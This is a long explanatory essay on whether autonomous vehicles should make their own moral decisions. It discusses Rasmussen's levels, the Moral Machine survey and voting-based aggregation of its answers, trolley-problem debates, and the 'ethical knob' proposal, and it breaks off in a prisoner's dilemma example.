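# Ethical and legal obstacles to letting autonomous vehicles make their own moral decisions

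## What a knowledge-based moral decision in driving is

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that can do all the driving itself, at least under some conditions, without a person watching the road. *Goodness behind a wheel*, an article on moral judgement in simulated traffic, notes that such vehicles already operate in some American cities. Most of what they do, such as keeping their lane, stopping at red lights and letting pedestrians cross, raises no moral difficulty. Occasionally, though, a driver ought to do two things but cannot do both, and no traffic rule settles which takes priority. A human driver then makes a judgement and answers for it afterwards. Philosophers, engineers and lawmakers have argued for more than a decade over whether the vehicle should make that judgement itself, and many of them think it should not.

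Some of that reluctance is doubt about whether a machine can weigh safety against fairness or law at all. The rest concerns moral decision authority, the standing to settle a choice between competing values. The two are easy to confuse, but a person can have the ability to make a decision without the authority to make it. For example, a bank clerk may be able to work out a fair division of a dead customer's estate but have no authority to divide it.

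### Rasmussen's three levels

The term "knowledge-based" comes from industrial safety. In 1983 Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, distinguished three levels at which people control their actions. He wanted to predict how operators of large, dangerous plants would behave during normal operation and in unforeseen emergencies.

Skill-based behaviour is practised control that runs without conscious attention, such as holding a car in its lane. People who are good at it usually cannot explain how they do it. In rule-based behaviour, a person responds to a familiar situation with a stored rule, which they learned from experience, instruction or somebody else and can state if asked. Knowledge-based behaviour is needed when no stored rule fits the situation. The person has to make the goal explicit, think up several plans, use a mental model of how things work to predict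 each plan's results, and pick the plan that serves the goal best.

The same information can play a different part at each level. To a driver easing off the pedal, the shrinking gap to the car in front is a continuous signal. A red traffic light is a sign that triggers the rule "stop". If the light has stayed red for ten minutes at an empty junction, the driver has to reason about how traffic lights work and may conclude that this one is broken. Rasmussen thought people find the shift to reasoning hard, and he illustrated this with testimony from the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. During the accident, they kept looking for the right emergency procedure among several, although nobody had written one for what was happening.

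Rasmussen's scheme described people, and the engineer Thomas Sheridan extended it to machines in 2017. According to Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Sheridan placed ordinary feedback control at the skill level, adaptive control at the rule level, and more advanced automation, including deep learning and neural networks, at the knowledge level. Their car example for the skill level is a feedback mechanism that switches on the brake light when the driver presses the brake pedal. For the rule level, it is adaptive cruise control, which follows a rule by monitoring the vehicles ahead and adjusting speed to keep a safe distance. They note that a person and a machine reach such results by different mechanisms, and that only the outputs are comparable.

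They give no driving example for the top level, but one would be a vehicle waiting first in the queue at a red light when an ambulance comes up behind it with its siren on. The traffic code obliges drivers to make way for ambulances. It also obliges them to keep off the crossing while someone is on it, and a man with a walking frame is halfway over. Suppose the code does not rank these duties. The vehicle must then either put the man at risk by edging forward or delay a patient by waiting.

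To choose well, someone has to estimate how much room the man has, how long the light will stay red and how urgent the ambulance's trip is likely to be. These are predictions of the kind Rasmussen had in mind. Someone also has to decide how much risk to one stranger is acceptable for the sake of another, and Rasmussen's scheme is less useful for that. His operator tests plans against a goal he already has, but the vehicle at the crossing has two goals, and prediction can't determine which matters more.

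A knowledge-based moral decision is one that no practised routine or stored rule settles and in which the options serve competing values. Many decisions are knowledge-based or moral, but not both. Finding a way round a flooded street takes reasoning but no moral judgement. Braking for a child matters morally, but the driver does not need to weigh the options.

A knowledge-based moral decision also doesn't have to happen in an emergency or inside the vehicle. Himmelreich (2020), in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy*, asks whether self-driving cars should make unprotected left turns across oncoming traffic. The risk of any single turn is negligible, but over a large fleet the risks add up to a significant number of expected injuries. Avoiding the turns would presumably lengthen passengers' trips. Whoever designs the fleet's behaviour has to weigh the injuries against the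 delay, months before a car reaches any particular junction. The car then only follows the resulting rule, so the same moral question can be knowledge-based for the developer and rule-based for the car.

### Who watches the road

The numbered levels of driving automation are a separate scale, and a high level does not imply knowledge-based behaviour. The Society of Automotive Engineers defines six levels, from no automation (level zero) to full automation (level five), according to *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a survey on public debates about these vehicles. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* points out that the levels correspond more to the driver's involvement than to technical sophistication. For moral decisions, the levels matter only for who watches the road and who takes over when the system reaches its limits.

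At level two and below, a person watches the road the whole time. At level three the system drives and the person may look away, but must take over when the system signals. A level-four system needs no such person within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. Level five removes that limit. If a level-four vehicle cannot or should not continue, it has nobody on board to hand over to, so it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state.

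A vehicle that follows the stored rule "When in doubt, stop" has nothing to weigh. The rule is probably often good enough, but it fails at the crossing with the ambulance, where standing still is itself one of the two breaches of duty. Handing the choice to a person at level three does not look promising either if that person has been reading and the situation lasts three seconds.

### Whether the obstacle is moral or technical

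Townsend and colleagues write that vehicle automation that engages in knowledge-based processing, the top level, is "not yet available". They attribute this largely to ethical, moral and legal issues that call for input from end users and stakeholders (anyone affected by, or responsible for, what the vehicle does). If they are right, better sensors and more computing power will not be enough to produce a car that makes moral decisions, because engineering cannot supply the input that is needed first.

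They offer little support for this, citing only two works. One is a paper by the philosopher Geoff Keeling on why trolley problems matter for automated vehicles. The other is a 2021 article by the engineers Siegel and Pappas, who start from a hypothetical dilemma facing a self-driving car and explain the main ethical theories in simple terms. Siegel and Pappas then relate these theories to methods of building driving systems, such as behaviour cloning (copying recorded human driving) and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), and find some methods better suited than others to incorporating a value system. They also warn that ordinary software development tends to reduce complex problems to black-and-white decisions.

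In their summary, Siegel and Pappas discuss how to build values into highly automated cars. They treat morals and ethics as further "capabilities" to add alongside the driving technology, and ask how adding them might speed up or slow down adoption. This supports part of what Townsend and colleagues say, namely that value systems still need work and affect public acceptance. It does not show that ethical and legal issues are the main reason knowledge-based vehicles are missing. If anything, calling ethics a capability suggests that the gap is technical.

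Mary Cummings, an engineer who works on human interaction with automation, has a rival, technical explanation, which is that self-driving cars do not handle uncertainty well enough. In EE World's *researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, she says that they will be only partially capable and potentially very dangerous until they can master uncertainty at least as well as people do wherever knowledge-based reasoning is required. *Informing Autonomous System Design Through the Lens of Skill-, Rule-, and Knowledge-Based Behaviors* (Cummings, 2018) relates Rasmussen's levels to expertise and uncertainty, to help designers decide which functions to give to machines and which to people. In a talk recorded in a National Academies report, she said that automating skills can be straightforward, given good sensors. On this view, vehicles fall short at the knowledge-based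 level because they cannot cope with what they have not met before, and they would still fall short if everybody agreed on the ethics. Her warning is several years old, and driving systems have improved since. But engineers could in principle remove the obstacle she describes, unlike the one Townsend and colleagues have in mind.

Their own article does not consistently give the moral explanation. In its discussion section they cite a lack of ability, writing that autonomous agents "currently cannot undertake knowledge-based processing" because it requires understanding the wider context, the alternatives and the likely consequences. They also refer to ability elsewhere, when they say that humans currently have better awareness of morals and norms. Early on they stipulate, "for the purposes of this paper", that human stakeholders make the moral choice and the agent merely executes it. They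 leave open that agents might one day make moral choices through machine learning.

Sheridan's version of the levels creates a further problem. If neural networks count as knowledge-level automation, then any car that uses one to recognise pedestrians has already reached the top level, which nobody in this debate believes. In Rasmussen's scheme, recognition is lower-level work regardless of the software used, so it is more sensible to read the levels as classifying tasks rather than the techniques used to perform them.

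The claim by Townsend and colleagues is therefore unproven as an explanation of why the technology looks the way it does. It holds up better as a claim that people affected by such choices should have a say in them, however clever the vehicle becomes. Assessing that version requires separating three questions that the original sentence combines.

### Can it, may it, and who answers

Whether a system can weigh options is a question for engineers, and the answer depends on how much "weigh" is meant to include. Some programs already return moral verdicts. Townsend and colleagues mention Delphi, a 2021 model trained on a large set of people's judgements about everyday situations to predict what people would say about new ones. Such a prediction may be accurate without being a good reason for anything. *Goodness behind a wheel* argues that autonomous vehicles could pursue ethical goals more consistently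 than human drivers because they react faster and process more data. That seems plausible, but it concerns only how well a vehicle carries out a goal that somebody has already chosen.

Whether the system may settle the matter is a question of authority. In the Communications of the ACM version of the essay, Himmelreich notes that even if everyone agreed that eating meat is wrong, people might still hold that a private company lacks the authority to regulate meat consumption. Similarly, finding the best available trade-off between a pedestrian's risk and a patient's delay does not give a carmaker, or the software that applies the trade-off, the right to impose it. Nor can the maker claim that the engineering left no choice. The technology "does not dictate" which value to prioritise, according to a reply to the social scientist Jack Stilgoe in *How Driverless Cars Think*, published in Issues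 in Science and Technology.

Companies make value-laden design choices all the time, such as how loud a horn is or how a bonnet crumples, and hardly anyone asks for a public mandate. That is some reason to doubt that every such choice needs one, and it suggests that a firm's authority is a matter of degree. The more a choice shifts serious risk between people who never agreed to it, the weaker the case for leaving it to a private firm. How a large fleet makes left turns seems to be a choice of this kind.

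A legislature could allow vehicles to make moral decisions without settling who pays or who takes the blame if a decision turns out badly. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) consider holding either the manufacturer or the user responsible. They ask whether lawmakers should shape the manufacturer's liability to help the technology along. The user's responsibility would rest on a duty to watch the traffic and intervene when necessary. They report a moral doubt about this second option, that blaming someone for another person's death may be a form of defamation. This doubt is hard to dismiss if the user never had a real chance to intervene.

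Deciding in advance also changes what people can be blamed for. New America's *The Moral Gray Space of AI Decisions* compares a human driver who swerves into another car in an emergency with a self-driving car that does the same. Others may forgive the human for a panicked reflex. The self-driving car's manoeuvre was scripted or otherwise predetermined, even if the system learned it from data, so it looks more like premeditated injury, which both ethics and law treat far more harshly. Moving the moral choice from the road to the design office therefore may not make it safer for everyone involved, because people who had time to think can't be excused for acting without it.

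### Four places to put the decision

An early list of who could make such decisions comes from the computer scientist Virginia Dignum. Dignum (2017), in *Responsible Autonomy*, identifies four ways to design decision-making for autonomous systems:

- Human control. A person or group of persons is responsible for the decision. The system may drive while the human supervises, as with an autopilot, or the human may act while the system supervises, which she calls a "guardian angel". Either way the person needs enough information at the moment of intervening.
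- Regulation. The environment incorporates or constrains the decision, so that the system never gets into a moral dilemma. Her example is the smart highway, where the road infrastructure controls the vehicles.
- Artificial moral agents. The system itself evaluates the moral and social consequences of what it might do, uses the result in its decision, and can explain its behaviour in moral terms.
- Random. The system picks a course by chance, on the reasoning that if both options are wrong it may be better not to choose deliberately at all.

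Dignum distinguishes accountability (answerability, blameworthiness and liability) from responsibility (being in charge of something or being its cause). She says neither is possible under the random option. Her text suggests that an artificial moral agent is responsible without being accountable, since the machine can be identified as the cause of the decision even when it cannot answer for it. But her table of mechanisms assigns both to the system, with accountability coming "by explanation". The text is more convincing, at least for driving, because a car that explains why it moved onto the crossing gives the injured man some information but cannot compensate him or stand trial.

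The table also leaves out the list's random option and renames human control "User Control", with accountability and responsibility delegated to the user. For a private car with a licensed driver, the two names might mean the same thing. In a driverless taxi, the user is a passenger, while the person with any control may be an employee of the operator in another building. It therefore matters which of them "user" refers to.

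Regulation, in Dignum's sense, works best where someone controls the whole environment. No one has that control over city streets, and no infrastructure can prevent every encounter between an ambulance and a slow pedestrian at a crossing. Her table suggests a looser version, in which institutions monitor the system and people do the moral reasoning "off-line", turning values into norms and norms into behaviour before the vehicle sets out. Townsend and colleagues want something similar, with stakeholders writing the rules and their exceptions. The vehicle would then need no moral authority of its own, but it would still have to recognise which rule applies, and it would be stuck again whenever it met a conflict the stakeholders had not foreseen.

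## The Moral Machine survey and public preferences as a source of norms

To turn values into rules before a vehicle sets out, people must first find out what those values are. The best-known attempt is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere opened in June 2016. It showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked them to choose which of two groups would die. Philosophers call this kind of case a dilemma or an unavoidable accident, because every available manoeuvre harms or endangers someone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million such choices from 233 countries and territories. Other researchers have since put the same kind of dilemma to language models.

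### How the survey worked

Participants were self-selected. The site spread online, visitors could share their results with friends, and by March 2017 it ran in ten languages. Each session consisted of 13 dilemmas. In one, if the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors had to choose one of the two outcomes.

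The researchers varied nine factors. Six concerned the victims: humans or pets, many or few, young or old, women or men, fit or overweight, and high or low in social status. The other three were whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether the group was inside the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. These combine into about 26 million dilemmas, too many to test one by one, so a program drew them at random.

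The random draw allowed Awad and colleagues to estimate the effect of a single attribute. For age, they took the dilemmas that set a younger group against an older one and subtracted how often respondents spared the older group from how often they spared the younger. The other attributes, such as legality and swerving, varied at random across these dilemmas, so their influence averages out. Where attributes could not vary freely, the researchers restricted the comparison. Passengers cannot jaywalk, for example, so the researchers compared them with pedestrians only in scenes without a crossing signal.

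The difference for age was 0.49. Since one of the two groups always survives, this means respondents spared the younger group roughly three times in four. A difference of zero would mean age did not affect their choices.

### What people chose

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The weakest was for letting the car stay on course, at 0.06, or a split of about 53 to 47. Respondents also leaned towards sparing people crossing legally, people of higher status, the fit and women, and slightly towards sparing pedestrians over passengers. When a character stood alone on one side, the probability of being spared was 0.15 higher for a girl than for an adult man or woman, and 0.16 lower for a cat. A character labelled "criminal" ranked between the cat and the dog.

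About 490,000 people also filled in a survey about themselves. Men and women, rich and poor, religious and non-religious respondents all leaned the same way on every attribute, though some groups had stronger preferences than others.

Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters, based on how similar their nine preferences were. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster combines Latin America with France and some territories under French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern cluster, which also had a strong preference for sparing women and a weaker preference than the other clusters for sparing humans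 over pets. All three clusters favoured lawful pedestrians to about the same moderate degree.

The choices also varied with economic and legal conditions in respondents' countries. Respondents from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers. In countries with greater economic inequality, people distinguished more sharply between executives and homeless people.

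### Approving of a car and buying it

Participants in the Moral Machine survey answered as citizens about what a car should do, but people may answer differently as customers. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015, published in *Science* in 2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan asked people both what was moral and what they would buy. Participants thought the most moral way to program a car was to have it kill its passenger for the greater good, but they were less willing to buy such a car, especially when they imagined family members riding in it.

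This is a social dilemma. Pedestrians are safer if all cars minimise total harm, but each buyer is safer in a car that protects its passengers. The usual remedy is a law that binds everybody, as with exhaust limits. But participants disapproved of regulation requiring cars to minimise harm, and said they would be less likely to buy an autonomous vehicle under it. If autonomous vehicles turn out to be safer than human drivers, such a law could lead to more deaths by putting buyers off.

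*Science* published six surveys, and *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that participants who imagined themselves alone in the car still slightly preferred the harm-minimising version. This makes the conflict less severe, because most cars carry only one person. What people say they would buy is also weak evidence when the product isn't for sale. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) similarly cautions that public surveys may not fully reflect the real situation.

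Even so, it is hard to tell from the surveys what the public prefers, because the same people endorsed a principle, declined to buy a car that follows it and opposed a law requiring it. A regulator who wants to follow public opinion would first have to choose among these responses.

### Turning answers into a vote

A vehicle cannot poll the public in the half-second before a crash. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed holding the poll in advance and storing the result. They accept that ethicists have not agreed on the right principles, and they suggest using society's combined opinion instead. Their method has four steps:

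1. Collect comparisons. They used 18,254,285 choices that 1,303,778 people had made on the Moral Machine site. They described each outcome with 23 numbers, including how many of each type of character would die, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.
2. Model each voter. The model is a list of 23 weights, written β. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives an outcome's average score for that voter. Since people are not perfectly consistent, the model lets the actual score vary randomly around this average. The probability that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is Φ(β·(x − z)), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. A computer finds the weights that make the voter's real answers most probable.
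3. Average the weights of all the voters into one list.
4. On the road, use the averaged weights to score every outcome still open to the car, and choose the highest. This step is only for cases in which the car has no technical way left to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it.

As an illustration, suppose there are only two voters and two weights:

| | Per adult killed | Per child killed | Score if two adults die | Score if one child dies |
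|---|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | −1 | −3 | −2 | −3 |
| Second voter | −2 | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| Average | −1.5 | −2.5 | −3 | −2.5 |

The first voter would let the two adults die, and the second would let the child die. The car chooses the child's death because it has the higher average score. The second voter has the stronger preference, with a gap of 2 between the scores, compared with 1 for the first voter. Strength here means consistency, so someone who always answers the same way gets larger weights, and has more influence on the average, than someone who wavers.

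In ordinary elections, different voting rules can produce different winners from the same ballots. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that their model avoids this problem. In the model, if outcome a has at least as high an average score as outcome b, then any ranking that puts a above b is at least as probable as the same ranking with the two swapped. It follows that b cannot win unless a wins too, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. Most familiar rules meet these conditions, including plurality voting (the most first places wins) and the Borda count (points for each place). They would all accept the outcome with the highest average score, which the car can find using only multiplication and addition.

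They then tested how much the averaging loses. With two options, the stored weights picked the same winner as a simulated vote among the individual models in 98.2% of 3,000 test cases, and with ten options in 95.1%. The averaging therefore loses little, but this does not show that the individual models describe the voters correctly. Each model has 23 weights, fitted to an average of about 14 answers per person. In a separate test on invented voters whose true preferences were known, 30 answers per voter produced the right winner 84.3% of the time, and 100 answers raised this to 92.4%. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that 14 may be too few, and point to later work that improves the predictions by assuming that voters resemble one another.

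A car running this program only follows a stored rule, but it is hard to say who had the authority to set that rule. The Moral Machine site was created to study how people make such moral decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues put the answers to a new use, although judging 13 cartoon scenarios is quite different from agreeing to write a traffic rule.

They describe a better electorate, which some of them had worked with at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that has to decide which organisation receives each food donation. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered as many as 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. These voters knew the work and had a stake in the results. Practically everyone has a stake in what happens on the roads, so an equally well-informed electorate would be much harder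 to assemble. It would also need protection from people who try to gain an advantage by lying or voting several times. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), which extends the theory to other voting rules, leaves open how to stop them.

### From "people prefer" to "vehicles should"

The Moral Machine's sample is an obvious weakness. Men made up 70% of participants, and most respondents were university-educated and in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues re-weighted their American respondents to match census figures for age, gender, income and education, and only the preference for sparing pedestrians changed much. This is only partly reassuring, because it assumes that, say, the older women who visited the site think like the older women who did not.

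To calculate a world average, the researchers also had to decide how much weight to give each country, which better sampling would not settle. Counting every answer equally favours countries with many respondents. Giving each country the same weight puts Luxembourg on a par with China, and weighting by population gives the largest countries the most influence. Awad and colleagues consider all three methods defensible but open to criticism. Choosing among them requires a judgement about whose opinion should count.

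The dilemmas also assume a certainty that drivers never have. In the survey, respondents are told that the figure ahead is a child and that she will die. A real system might estimate that hard braking carries a 3% risk of injuring its passenger, while swerving carries a 1% risk of killing a cyclist. Someone who would spare five people over one may have no settled view on how to weigh those risks. Awad and colleagues admit that the assumption is technologically unrealistic, and say they needed it to keep the project manageable.

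The survey's results also raise the problem of discrimination. In 2017, the German government's ethics commission proposed prohibiting any distinction by personal features such as age, which conflicts directly with one of the survey's strongest results. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, doubt that people really want unequal treatment. They ran several studies with revised questions and concluded that the trolley-style format had produced the apparent preference.

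The format gave visitors who thought that gender should not matter no way to say so. If such a visitor chose the woman as a tie-breaker, that choice counted as much as one made from firm conviction. The estimates measure how often people chose one side, not how much they cared. They also depend on which comparisons the researchers included. In their supplement, Awad and colleagues expect that including dilemmas between similar groups, such as men against men, would halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species.

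Even if the preferences were real, stable and correctly measured, it would still be unclear whether a majority's taste justifies a norm. One argument that it might, which Noothigattu and colleagues quote from an earlier paper, is that people's idiosyncratic moral mistakes cancel out in a large group. But averaging removes only the errors that people do not share. If most respondents undervalue homeless people a little, collecting a million more answers will only measure that prejudice more precisely. Given the link with economic inequality, a carmaker that followed local opinion would discriminate most against the poor in the countries where they are already worst off.

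A second argument, from Awad and colleagues, is that a solution on which all ethicists agreed would be useless if citizens rejected it and kept using ordinary cars. This is a good reason to find out what the public thinks, but it does not make the public right, any more than the agreement about meat in Himmelreich's example would give a company the authority to regulate it.

The survey's defenders mostly accept this. Awad and colleagues write that policymakers should not treat the data as "the final word on societal preferences", and need not follow public opinion even where it is clear. They think a government that gives children no special status should expect to have to explain why, and should prepare for the anger when a car kills a child. In the accepted manuscript, they also hoped the experiment would prompt governments to hold inclusive public consultations, and warned that preferences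 may change once real people have died. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*, a page about the Moral Machine, likewise presents such research as a way to understand what might undermine trust in driverless cars.

This seems a sufficient reply to the charge of ethics by opinion poll. However, it reduces the survey to a forecast of public reaction, and it does little to defend the voting system, in which the data do determine the outcome, at least where the law doesn't settle the matter. Noothigattu and colleagues say they want to add ethical and legal principles over time, and they ask whether gender and profession should be among the features. Leaving them out would be an improvement, but whoever decides to do so overrules the voters before their votes are counted, and the authority to do that needs its own justification.

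### Are trolley problems relevant to driving?

Some critics reject the Moral Machine's whole approach, which descends from the trolley problem, a thought experiment by the philosopher Philippa Foot in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless the driver steers it towards one. *A Deeper Look at Autonomous Vehicle Ethics* (Rhim, Lee and colleagues, 2021) lists four reasons why many researchers dismiss this approach. The scenarios are too simple, leaving out regulation and responsibility. They favour a particular moral theory from the start, which biases the results. They invite unfair choices based on personal features. They also rely on a single doctrine, usually utilitarianism (judging an act by its outcome), although human morality is more varied.

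The objection about simplicity is more serious than those about bias and reliance on one doctrine. As an example of bias, Rhim and colleagues cite people who approve of harm-minimising cars but would not buy them. A simpler explanation is that people have different interests as citizens and as customers. The charge of relying on one doctrine is odd because Rhim and colleagues also describe the trolley problem as a test of whether people prefer utilitarianism or a morality of rules.

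Geoff Keeling, in a 2020 paper cited by Townsend and colleagues, defends trolley cases against critics who think these cases have little to do with real driving. One defence is that thought experiments are simple on purpose. An engineer can learn what gravity contributes by calculating how a car would roll down a frictionless slope, without expecting to find such a slope. Similarly, we can compare a passenger's claim to protection with a pedestrian's by holding everything else fixed. The question is harder when outcomes are uncertain, but it still needs an answer. Such crashes are rare, but Awad and colleagues argue that people still need to agree in advance on the principles that apply to them.

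This is a good defence of using trolley cases in moral argument, where people have to give reasons and a counterexample can expose a bad principle. It is a weaker defence of polling people about trolley cases, because a poll records their verdicts but not their reasons.

Another defence, which Bonnefon and others made in 2019, concerns the whole fleet. Saarinen (2024) summarises it in *Ethical autonomous vehicles*, a master's thesis from the University of Turku in Finland. They argued that a single crash rarely looks like a trolley problem, but all crashes taken together do. For instance, a certain way of driving might save 2.1 pedestrians across the fleet for every driver killed. Whoever chose that way of driving made a trade between the two groups, even if no car ever faced a dilemma. Himmelreich's left turns involve the same kind of trade.

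The fleet argument is persuasive, and it shows that the most important preference in the Moral Machine is the one between people inside and outside the car. A fleet's driving style distributes risk between these two groups, but hardly between doctors and the homeless. Respondents had only a weak preference between the two groups, and Awad and colleagues say in their manuscript that it seems too weak to be fully relevant to policy debates. The survey is therefore least informative about the trade-off that engineers cannot avoid.

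### Asking people to defend their answers

Saarinen's own study used a different method to consult the public. It began with five interviews in which people had to justify their choices in trolley-style crashes. A group discussion followed. It was based on discourse ethics, which holds that a norm is sound if those concerned could agree to it after an open exchange of reasons. The aim was a majority consensus.

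The results differ sharply from the Moral Machine's. Participants fiercely opposed giving priority by age or similar features. They wanted the car to confine harm to whoever was responsible for the danger, according to rules laid down in advance, rather than minimise total harm. They also wanted it to behave predictably for other road users.

Saarinen suggests that people favour the young only in studies where they do not have to defend this preference. That fits what Bigman and Gray found by other means, but five interviews and one discussion are very weak evidence of public preferences. Alternatively, participants may have kept quiet about their preference for children because others were listening. Distinguishing between these explanations would take a much larger study that compares private answers before and after discussion.

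Saarinen's participants held the car's user responsible by default, so they thought the user should bear the harm unless someone else had created the risk. This makes sense for a driver, but it is much harder to justify for a passenger asleep in a driverless taxi, who chose neither the manoeuvre nor the rule behind it.

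## The ethical knob and the passenger's choice

It might be fairer to hold passengers responsible for a crash if they could choose the rule the car follows. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) proposed a control that lets passengers set in advance whose life the car will favour in an unavoidable accident.

### How a setting changes the manoeuvre

The basic knob has three settings. On the altruistic setting, the car always sacrifices its own passengers to save other people, and on the egoistic setting it does the reverse. The impartial setting gives every life the same weight, so the car minimises the number of deaths. Contissa and colleagues applied the settings to three dilemmas from the social-dilemma surveys of Bonnefon and colleagues:

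| If the car stays on course | If it swerves | Altruistic | Impartial | Egoistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several pedestrians die | One passer-by dies | Swerves | Swerves | Swerves |
| One pedestrian dies | The passenger dies | Swerves | Follows a preset default or picks at random | Stays on course |
| Several pedestrians die | The passenger dies | Swerves | Swerves | Stays on course |

The setting makes no difference in the first dilemma because the passenger is not in danger. In the other two it decides who dies.

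Since real cars face risks of death rather than certain deaths, Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob that turns smoothly. Its position sets the weight of the passenger's life, from 0 to 1, and the other person's life gets the remainder. For each manoeuvre, the car multiplies the endangered person's chance of dying by the weight of that person's life, then chooses the manoeuvre with the lower result.

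Suppose a passenger gives their own life a weight of 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for a pedestrian. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and staying on course has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and staying on course scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves because that score is lower. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, staying on course would score only 0.28, and the car would hit the pedestrian, whereas a car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve.

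A car with its knob set to 0.6 protects its passenger whenever the passenger's risk is more than two-thirds of the pedestrian's. At 0.95, the threshold falls to about a nineteenth, so the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal, and they leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow.

### Liability and insurance

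Part of the case for the knob is legal. Contissa and colleagues start with human drivers. They think a driver who did nothing to create the danger could stay on course in all three dilemmas without being punished. In the first, staying on course lets people die, which the law condemns less than deliberately killing someone. In the other two, the driver can plead necessity. This defence covers people who commit an offence to escape a serious, present danger that they did not cause and could not otherwise avoid, if the offence is proportionate to the danger.

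Programmers have a weaker claim to the necessity defence than drivers because they are in no danger, and it is controversial whether necessity covers someone who kills one stranger to save another. Contissa and colleagues think no jurisdiction could justify programming a car to kill several pedestrians rather than its one passenger, even though a driver might go unpunished for the same choice.

The knob gives the choice back to someone whose own life is at stake, so the defence may apply again. It would protect the passenger from criminal punishment, but the passenger might still have to pay compensation. Insurers would presumably charge more for the egoistic setting. The maker would have to offer the settings and ensure that the car follows them, and would share liability if the knob allowed an illegal choice. Contissa and colleagues expect the maker's lighter liability to help bring the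 cars to market.

The necessity defence is weak on timing. Contissa and colleagues accept that a passenger cannot rely on the distinction between killing and letting die, because the passenger sets the knob before the accident. But necessity requires a present danger, and a passenger setting the knob in the driveway is not in danger, so choosing in advance may rule out this defence too. The problem seems to arise even at mild settings, whereas Contissa and colleagues question the defence only at extreme ones, such as when a passenger who values their own life 99 times as much as a stranger's avoids a 2% risk by causing a certain death.

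### The car as a moral proxy

The moral case for letting passengers choose comes largely from the philosopher Jason Millar. In medicine, a moral proxy is someone who makes healthcare decisions for a patient who cannot. In *Technology as Moral Proxy*, Millar (2015) argues that devices can also be moral proxies. One of his examples is an implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart when it fails. While switched on, the device will try to resuscitate the patient, even if the patient has asked doctors not to. Turning it off respects that wish. Whoever chooses the setting therefore makes a moral decision, which the device carries out on their behalf.

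Millar's driving example is the tunnel problem. A child trips and falls in front of a narrow tunnel, and a self-driving car must either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. If Google's engineers have programmed the car to go straight, it acts as Google's proxy in a life-or-death decision for the passenger, who may believe he ought to die for the child. Millar considers this paternalistic because the engineers never asked the passenger, even if they happen to pick what he would have wanted.

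Millar had made a similar argument in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). He compares the passenger with a cancer patient, who decides whether to have chemotherapy even if the doctor knows more about it. Like Himmelreich, he denies that technical skill gives designers moral authority over users. But he would have cars ask only about choices serious enough to warrant the passenger's input.

Contissa and colleagues also argue that if makers fixed the setting themselves, they would tend to protect passengers, because passengers choose which car to buy or rent. A compulsory impartial setting might put buyers off, as the social-dilemma surveys suggest. The knob would avoid both problems by letting people follow their own convictions. Nyholm (2018) notes in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* that giving people some choice may also make it easier to hold them responsible for the result.

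Millar's comparison with medicine gives a good reason to doubt that Google may decide for the passenger, but it does not show that the passenger may decide for the child, who has no control over the setting and has not agreed to the risk. Patients who refuse chemotherapy risk their own lives, while a passenger who chooses the egoistic setting risks the child's. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović makes a similar objection in Kantian terms. He argues that a selfish setting uses other people merely as a means, because nobody can presume their consent to being run over.

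The altruistic setting can have the same problem. If two strangers share a taxi and one sets the knob to altruistic, that person has volunteered the other's life as well as their own.

### The argument for one mandatory setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller opposed personal settings in a 2017 article that had appeared online before the knob proposal. They argued that people who want to survive should prefer one mandatory setting that minimises total harm. Free choice, they argued, would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by being selfish whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if nobody had been selfish.

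An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Anna and Ben each own a car and choose its setting. The numbers are units of risk, first to Anna and then to Ben, and lower is better.

| | Ben chooses impartial | Ben chooses selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Anna chooses impartial | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| Anna chooses selfish | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

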